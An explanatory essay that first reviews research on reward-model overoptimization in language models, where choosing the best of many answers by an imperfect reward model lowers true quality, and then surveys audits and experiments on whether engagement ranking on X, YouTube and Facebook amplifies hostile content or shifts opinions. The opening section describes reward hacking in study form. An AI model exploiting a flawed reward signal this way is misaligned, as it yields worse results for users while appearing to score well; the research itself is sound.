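
### Experiments with best-of-n

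The best evidence on what selection does to an imperfect score comes from language models, because researchers can vary the number of answers and check every winner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the classic experiment. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, had a small one pick the best of $n$ answers, and recorded the large model's score for that answer.

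The large model's score rose at first and then fell. It fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The researchers settled on this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller.

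Under the formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Best-of-n declines slowly because divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If the score peaked at 100 answers, the chosen answer would stay better than a random one until $n$ reached about five million.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers point out that regressional noise could not have caused the fall, because with bell-shaped noise the true score should keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy.

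Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that this rise and fall is one of only four possible patterns. Let $v(u)$ be the average true value, never negative and never above some fixed limit, of items at percentile $u$ of the proxy. The expected true value of the best of $n$ is then

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 v(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, $f$ can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the feed example with a weight of 2 on provocation, $f$ falls steadily, so no amount of tuning would do better than picking at random.

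A score that is wrong about only a few items can make true value rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose an item's true value equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except that everything in the top 5% is worthless. The score is then exactly right about 95% of the pool. A random item is worth 0.45 on average. The highest-scoring of 4 random items is worth 0.62 on average, which is the peak. The highest-scoring of 14 is worth less than a random item, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth less than 0.01.

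Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Their proxy was right except among its own highest scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Their remedy, hedging, is to select less hard, for example by drawing fewer answers or by picking at random with better odds for higher scores. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, hedging beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about 50 draws upwards. However, finding the right setting requires a sample of true scores, and a feed that ranks by engagement does so because it doesn't have them.

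In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used questions with definite right answers, so they could measure accuracy without relying on a model's judgment. A language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and an existing reward model picked one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

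Adding answers to a pool never removes a correct one, so the pool became more likely to contain the right answer as it grew. But the reward model became less likely to pick that answer. This is very direct evidence that choosing can itself make results worse.

Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, then lowered an answer's score when the network predicted its features badly. With this penalty, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. Ignoring the reward model and picking the least unusual answer scored 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, better than choosing by the reward model at any pool size. Using the reward model therefore lowered accuracy on that benchmark, although on GSM8K combining it with the penalty still worked slightly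 better than the penalty alone.

The experiments used small language models answering test questions, and a better reward model would put the peak further out. But they show that a bad score can cause harm even when the system using it can only choose.

### The worst item as a limit

Defenders of selection can still argue that the worst item in the pool limits the damage. For a single pick, this is true by definition. In the feed example, the worst of 1,000 posts has an expected true value of −4.58, compared with −1.45 for the ranker's pick. But a pick can stay within this limit and still be worse than a random one, which would average 0. The limit also loosens as the pool grows, from −2.18 for ten posts to −4.58 for a thousand. In the example of the thousand dam plans with one hidden flaw, it still allows a burst dam.

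The pool restrains the search more effectively by limiting how provocative the posts can get. A system that could write its own posts under the formula $q + 2r$ could keep gaining by making them more provocative, while a ranker has to wait for a person to write something that provocative. Under a bell curve, such people are rare. Even in a pool of ten billion posts, the top post would have an expected value of −2.88, only about twice as bad as the top post out of a thousand. Choosing therefore pushes in the same direction as writing but not nearly as far, which seems the strongest point in favour of selection-only systems.

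How much more extreme the top post gets in a larger pool depends on the tail of the distribution. If the share of posts above a given level of provocation falls only as the inverse square of that level, the top post in a pool 100 times larger is typically ten times as provocative. People would still have written every post, but the ranker could select far worse ones.

The limit also covers only a single item shown once. A ranker that uses the same formula to fill a feed with 50 posts out of 1,500 chooses posts worth about −1.0 each on average. The worst post in the pool is far worse than that, and a moderator checking the chosen posts one at a time might pass nearly all of them. But someone who reads that feed every day sees more than 18,000 such posts in a year.

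## Does engagement ranking show people more extreme or hostile content?

Researchers who compared the ranked feed on Twitter, now X, with a chronological one found angrier posts and more hostility between political camps in the ranked feed. The evidence from YouTube is less clear. Most views of extreme videos there come from people who already subscribe to such channels, and about half of the views come through links on other sites. Recommendations seem to steer the heaviest viewers back towards more moderate videos.

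The evidence comes mainly from audits, in which outsiders record what a platform shows. Audits of feeds look for amplification, which means showing an item more often than some baseline would. For Twitter, the usual baseline is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Much of the disagreement arises because YouTube has no obvious equivalent.

### Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds

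For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, shuffled together, on how angry the author was, how angry the tweet made them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

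The table gives the ranked feed's average minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random chronological one 63% of the time, or 70% for political tweets. The ranked feed was also more partisan and more hostile towards political out-groups, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and its tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness after seeing tweets from the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that platforms want users to come back. The researchers got similar results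 when GPT-4 labelled the tweets instead of the readers.

The last row of the table matters most for selection-only systems. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The study's participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. For political tweets, the ranker therefore resembled the invented feed whose top post was worse than a random one.

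Some of the extra anger in Twitter's ranked feed could have come from its larger pool of posts rather than from how Twitter ordered them. The ranked feed included posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which the chronological feed left out.

### Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, this time by what that person said they wanted. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, −1 if the participant didn't, and 0 if the participant was indifferent. They then kept the ten tweets with the most points, breaking ties at random.

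This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, so people apparently wanted less hostility when it targeted their own side.

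When the researchers broke ties in favor of the less hostile tweet, hostile content fell a lot, and readers did not see more of their own side than in the other feeds. This is encouraging, but keeping ten tweets out of twenty is only about one bit of selection, and the engagement ranking had already picked half of the twenty. We can't tell from this what would happen if a platform ranked 1,500 candidates by stated preference.

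### Values, replies and X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the larger pool by comparing only posts from accounts a user follows, to see which ones X was more likely to promote into the For You feed. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. These users reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed.

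The researchers then compared the order of importance of the values in each set of posts with the user's own order. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 would mean they were reversed. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. Posts that X amplified scored −0.15. The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Both studies therefore found a mismatch for Democrats and a correlation near zero for Republicans.

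X was most likely to promote posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and it demoted posts about caring for people and being dependable. These results are also about the values in posts rather than their hostility, since a post praising tradition can be friendly. In an earlier study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, users re-ranked their feeds by values they picked themselves, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement order.

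Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain why a system that learns from users promotes posts they don't value. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement, but the 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. They suggest that when someone replies to a post to argue with it, the ranker learns that this person is likely to reply to such posts and shows more of them, which leads to more arguing.

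The evidence for this loop is thin. The personal engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Accounts for a general audience have been less careful. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an explainer by members of the team, calls the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they like, but the figures for likes and reposts contradict this.

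Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who posted that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts written to make people angry), and that X knew it. X did not answer a reporter's questions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that in July 2026 X gave the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost is probably the bonus for mutual contacts in X's August code, which multiplies the reply weight by four, not fifteen. The only evidence for the size of that drop in ragebait is Bier's statement. The admission about the reply predictor is easier to believe, because it reflects badly on a product Bier used to run.

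But a user's own quarrels can't be the whole explanation. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 fixed personas, built from census data and a survey of political types. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts. Again, the For You feed had more toxic and polarizing posts than the chronological Following feed. It also showed more right-leaning posts to users on both sides, and fewer left-leaning posts to right-leaning users. The accounts could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, but they never wrote a reply. X's ranking must have used something else to predict that toxic posts would hold their attention, perhaps the behaviour of other users or the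 agents' habit of opening arguments to read them.

### How the keenest users move a ranking

Engagement ranking can also promote extreme content when users aren't arguing with each other. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site that re-ranked ten articles about one event as people used it. Two articles came from each of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. Every visitor clicked one article and could then like or share it. A click added 1 point to the article's popularity, a like or share added a further $\eta$ points, and the article with the most points went to the top.

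The researchers first measured people's habits by showing 432 participants lists of articles in random order. Other things being equal, participants were 1.09 times as likely to click an article as the one just below it, so they were about twice as likely to click the top article as the tenth. They preferred articles that matched their own position. Those with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

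That last difference gives people with extreme views extra votes. With $\eta = 100$, a click from someone who likes or shares half the time adds on average

$$1 + 0.5 \times 100 = 51$$

points, while a click from someone who does so 35% of the time adds 36. The articles that extreme users prefer therefore climb. Once they are near the top, moderate users on the same side click them more often too, simply because they are near the top, and those clicks push them higher still.

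A second experiment with 1,534 people tested this. In one condition, everybody shared a list ranked by clicks alone. In the other, left, centre and right users each had their own list, and likes and shares earned the 100-point reward. With separate lists, left- and right-leaning users clicked extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and centrist articles 15–20% less often, while centrist users' clicks changed little. Centrist articles sank from an average rank of 2.4 out of ten on the shared list to 5.5 on the right's own list, while extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

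The ten articles stayed the same throughout, so the change came entirely from their order. But the result has several limits. The experiment introduced personal lists and the engagement reward together, and in simulations the personal lists had the larger effect. The reward was also heavy, counting a share 101 times as much as a click. The increase in extreme clicks was not statistically significant for climate news, and left and right did not move further apart on gender policy. D'Ignazi and colleagues see a similarity to Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to comments and shares.

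### The case that viewers look for extreme videos themselves

In the best-known criticism of a recommender, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube might be among the century's most powerful radicalizing instruments, because each recommendation led to something a little more extreme. People came to call this the rabbit hole. Defenders of the demand-side view reply, with good data, that the recommender gets blamed for content viewers went looking for.

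Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded, from July to December 2020, which YouTube videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended beside them. The researchers classed political channels as "extremist" if scholars or monitoring groups had labelled them white supremacist, alt-right or hateful. They classed channels as "alternative" if they were milder but presented discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel on the list.

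Only 6% of participants watched any extremist videos, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. About 85% of extremist views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. The figure for alternative channels was 93%. Roughly half of the views of both types came directly from a page outside YouTube, such as another social network or a search engine.

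The audience's attitudes also predated the study. Many of the same people had answered survey questions about women in 2018. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that a person with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week in 2020, and a person with the highest score would watch 383 minutes.

To count rabbit holes, the researchers required four things and applied them one after another.

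| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was of a more extreme type than the video before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Just 1% of participants reached an extremist video in this way.

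Chen and colleagues could see what YouTube recommended, but not what viewers would have watched if they had simply followed the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this with bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They drew 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, deliberately taking 93 from people who watched mostly far-right news, a group that made up about 1% of all histories. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

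Following recommendations made little difference for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the real person had chosen, and the gap grew with the person's taste for far-right content. In the researchers' regression, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 40 such videos would widen it by at least one standard deviation (0.08). When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few remained on the homepage for at least 90.

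These results are strong evidence that people watch extreme videos mainly because they already want to. Viewers of these videos held sympathetic views years earlier, subscribe to the channels and often reach them from outside YouTube. YouTube also recommends milder videos than the ones they choose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that closing the right-wing network Parler barely changed how much conspiracy content its users consumed, because they found it on other sites.

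This case still has gaps. A subscription shows that a viewer wants a channel, but not how they first found it. A recommendation in 2017 could have led to a subscription that counts as prior taste in 2020, and Chen and colleagues concede that YouTube may have radicalized the susceptible part of its audience before they started recording. A small share of viewers can also be a large number of people. YouTube has over 250 million active users in the United States, and 1% of them would be 2.5 million. Finally, 41% of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos led to other extremist videos.

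The real viewers also saw recommendations and chose among them, so the experiment compares choosing among recommendations with following them automatically. It shows that partisan viewers who choose for themselves watch more partisan videos than the average recommendation, but it can't show what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

### Audits that follow every recommendation

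Other audits of YouTube did find drift. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts (sock puppets) on 100 videos each from one part of the political spectrum. Each account then started from one of its training videos and followed YouTube's next suggestion up to twenty times in a row.

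The political slant of what the accounts saw hardly changed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the most left-wing accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79 and the most right-wing from 0.77 to 0.79. But the share of recommendations from channels on lists of conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic sources roughly doubled, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, before falling somewhat. On average, 36% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. A small share at each step can add up to this many accounts. If each of twenty steps had a 2% chance of leading to such a channel, a third of accounts would reach at least one.

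The increase is real but modest, and the accounts accepted every suggestion, which few people do. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to explain how such audits can find a path to extreme videos when browsing records show that few people follow it. In their explanation, extreme videos are niche, and an account that accepts every recommendation drifts into niches because the recommender links each video to others that the same people watched. Real users mostly skip a niche video when they see it in a list, since it has little to offer them. The recommender learns from this and shows the video less.

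That would be reassuring for most users, but much less so for the few with niche tastes. In Haroon and colleagues' audit, the most right-wing accounts fared worst. Of these accounts, 40% encountered a problematic channel, and very right-wing recommendations became 37% more common by the end of the recommendation trail. Even accounts trained on an equal mix of far-left and far-right videos got homepages that leaned right.

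Another audit, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 bots and reached the opposite conclusion about the direction of YouTube's lean. Haroon and colleagues scored each video by the politics of the Twitter users who shared it, while the other team trained its bots on six political categories taken from earlier work. Differences in how the teams sorted political content may explain part of the conflict, and the direction of the lean looks unsettled. Measuring it may not even make sense outside the American two-party system. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of the 2022 French presidential campaign, suggests that YouTube's news recommendations followed engagement patterns more than a channel's institutional standing.

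### Why the baseline changes the answer

Whether ranking appears to increase or reduce hostility depends on the baseline. Suppose that hostile posts make up 5% of all posts on a platform, 12% of posts from the accounts Anna follows, and 9% of her ranked feed. The hostile share of her ranked feed is nearly twice that of the platform as a whole, but a quarter lower than that of a chronological feed of the accounts she follows.

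The audits use different baselines. Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with the newest posts from followed accounts, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what a real person went on to watch, and Haroon and colleagues compared the tenth recommendation with the first. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that its bots received more Republican than Democratic videos. To check whether engagement could explain the skew, the researchers used a model of what TikTok would have shown if only views, likes, shares and comments had driven its choices. Measured against that baseline, a feed that promotes hostile posts only because they draw comments would show no amplification.

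No baseline for measuring the effect of ranking is neutral. Arvind Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *An Introduction to My Project* that speech platforms could not exist in recognizable form without algorithms, so there is no algorithm-free version to compare them with. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* points out that a chronological feed shows more from whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam. On YouTube, it would be useless because it would list every new video in the world. On Twitter, the ranker also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. Comparing the two feeds may therefore understate the ranker's effect.

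Platforms' rankers also learn from different signals. An angry reader on X can reply, and for years a reply was among the strongest signals a user could send. Most people who dislike a YouTube video stop watching it, which leads the recommender to show fewer videos like it. This difference could explain why the evidence that ranking amplifies hostile content is stronger for X, although nobody has tested the idea directly.

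It also matters when each study collected its data. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation then fell by half. Chen and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues both collected their data after that change, so their results can't rule out that Tufekci was right about the earlier system, which outsiders can no longer test. X's feed has also changed. Milli and colleagues studied it before the company published its code, and Epstein and colleagues studied it before the company changed how it treats replies.

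### What would settle it

According to Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable*, a useful measure of amplification should define the content in question and the baseline, count how often people see an item, separate the algorithm's effect from people's own behaviour, and state the period it covers. The audits of X do well on the first few requirements. Most of the YouTube studies struggle to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's behaviour, and none of the audits follows real users for long enough to see the ranker and its users adjust to each other.

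X could settle the question for its own feed by randomly assigning users to feeds that differ only in the weight on replies, with the same candidate posts available to everyone, and recording every post shown over several months. Its engineers must have come close to doing this when they changed the reply predictor in July 2026. Outsiders could now use the August code to score one set of candidates twice, once with the reply weight at 5 and once at 0, and count the hostile posts near the top each time. That would measure how the weight changes a single feed, but not how users would respond to the change.

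The experiment still missing for YouTube would hide recommendations from a random half of real viewers and record what both halves watch, on YouTube and elsewhere. If the demand-side view is right, heavy viewers of extreme channels would keep watching much the same things without recommendations. The small group of viewers who change matters more here than the average viewer, but would barely show up in a study of averages. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) starts from that group, using the viewing records of people who moved towards more extreme ideologies.

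## Does a ranked feed change what people think?

Experiments suggest that a ranked feed slightly changes what people think, and that the change can last after the ranking stops. Opinions about policies and events seem to change more easily than feelings about the opposing political party, which have shifted mainly when researchers changed how much hostile content people saw.

Audits of what a feed shows can't establish whether it changes what people think, because a post can annoy somebody for a minute without having a lasting effect. Milli and colleagues, for instance, asked readers how they felt about each party immediately after each tweet. To find out whether effects last, researchers have to randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them days or weeks later.

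Most of these surveys measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Respondents rate each party on a feeling thermometer, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave randomly chosen users of both platforms a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and colleagues reported the results in *Science* in 2023. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but their polarization and political attitudes did not measurably change.

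The same collaboration ran another experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), which reduced the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users then saw more content from other sources and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures. Showing people fewer reshared posts did not change their attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess.

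While the chronological experiment was running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. The paper in *Science* did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another Meta dataset to estimate their effect. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% between election day and early March. The last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks fall in that period, so for about half the experiment the researchers were probably comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

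This matters most for Guess and colleagues' finding that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share would still have been about 22% smaller without them (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that election misinformation may have been surging, in which case the measures reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24%.

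The effect on the attitude results is harder to judge. Facebook's ordinary ranking showed people more misinformation and might have polarized them more. If so, switching it off might have reduced polarization, but nobody has rerun the experiment to check.

Guess and colleagues replied in a letter to *Science*. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different alternative to Facebook's usual ranking might have given different results. But that caveat concerns the replacement feed, while the critics object that the usual ranking itself changed. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* is harsher. It describes the measures as a deliberate change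 to reduce polarization during data collection and objects that none of the collaboration's original papers explicitly mentioned them.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiment could only test removing ranking from people who already had it. On X in 2023, users could choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so outsiders could test both adding and removing ranking without the company's help.

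Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About three quarters already used the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other, regardless of their previous feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

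The table gives the changes in percentage points. Each column compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
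| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events into a single index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero, rather than back by a similar amount. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because the switch-off comparison had three times as many people as the switch-on comparison.

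Neither switch changed affective polarization or people's attachment to a party. People moved on particular issues without feeling any differently about Democrats and Republicans.

The shift was toward the kind of posts the ranker promoted. For several hundred participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts they would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organizations were 58% less common.

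Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that users' shift towards more conservative views could be an unintended by-product of ranking by engagement. The most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative, and the same kind of ranking might push users the other way elsewhere. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

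### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people followed. Some users follow accounts that the ranked feed shows them, and switching back to the chronological feed doesn't undo those follows.

The researchers tested this by looking at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher, a 60% increase, for those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had not. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The result calls for some caution because only 599 people in the whole study ran the extension at the end. But it shows how a ranker can have a lasting influence without writing anything. Users chose to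 follow accounts the ranker had introduced, and the chronological feed then kept delivering those accounts' posts.

Some notation makes the difference between the two comparisons easier to see. Let $A(F, m)$ be a user's opinion when the user follows the accounts in list $F$ and reads feed $m$, which is either ranked ($R$) or chronological ($C$). Let $F_0$ be the list before any exposure to ranking and $F_1$ the list afterwards. Then

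$$\text{on} = A(F_1, R) - A(F_0, C), \qquad \text{off} = A(F_1, C) - A(F_1, R)$$

When we add the two, the ranked feed cancels out:

$$\text{on} + \text{off} = A(F_1, C) - A(F_0, C)$$

That leaves only the effect of the changed list. If ranking affects people only through the accounts they follow, switching it off has no effect, even if switching it on had a large one.

The Meta experiment measured only the second difference. Most of its participants had presumably used a ranked feed for years before the researchers took it away. We would expect a result near zero if ranking had never affected their opinions, but also if it had affected them long before 2020. The experiment is good evidence that giving existing users a chronological feed for three months does not depolarize them, but much weaker evidence that ranking had no part in forming their views.

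Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation, because quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered participants' reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

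The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the two groups of users. The equations assume that both groups respond alike, but people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than those on the default feed, and they used X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they could not adjust for personality, and people who turn ranking off may also react to it differently.

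Opinions can also persist without reminders, so someone persuaded by a post in June may still believe it in September. The changes in following also look too small to explain the whole shift in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, which the first figure wouldn't count. Others may have been persuaded by posts in the ranked feed and kept their new opinions.

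The asymmetry also can't explain every null result from Facebook. Affective polarization did not change in the Facebook study, and switching ranking on did not change it on X either.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching between a chronological and a ranked feed changes many things at once. On X, the ranked feed has less news and more entertainment, and it adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Hostile political posts appear in both feeds. An experiment that moves only the hostile posts has a better chance of detecting their effect.

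Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such an experiment on X in the summer of 2024. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in November 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight traits, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. The server then returned the reordered feed, and the whole process took about three seconds at most.

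The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. Everyone saw the normal feed for three days, and then the researchers changed some participants' feeds for a week. One experiment moved hostile posts so far down that people rarely reached them, which cut exposure by 91%. The other inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Because the researchers had no access to X's full pool of posts, they took the extra posts from other participants' feeds. In both experiments, a control group kept the normal feed.

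In a survey the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effect did not detectably differ by party. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But the two experiments used different people, and their results point in opposite directions, as predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of two results at least this strong would be about 1 in 3,000.

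The 91% cut and the 23% increase had roughly equal effects, although the cut would have had about four times the effect if feelings changed in proportion to exposure. The intervals are wide enough to allow a four-to-one ratio, so the mismatch with exposure may be noise. Or an unfamiliar hostile post from somebody else's feed may have more effect than one more post of the kind a person sees every day.

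In short surveys inside the feed, anger also rose and fell by about 5 points out of 100, and sadness by about 4. The final survey found no difference in emotions, so these effects probably faded quickly. Nearly three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they tailored their answers to please the researchers.

The new ranking did not measurably change how often people visited X, liked posts or reposted them. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. A ranker optimized for engagement may therefore promote hostility partly because it promotes politics. On this evidence, a platform could show much less hostility without losing much engagement.

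Gauthier and colleagues note the contrast with their own result and suggest that affective polarization is too rigid for a general change of feed to shift it quickly. That seems plausible. If they are right, the lack of an effect from switching whole feeds is weak evidence about how a ranker designed to favour hostile posts could affect partisan feelings.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

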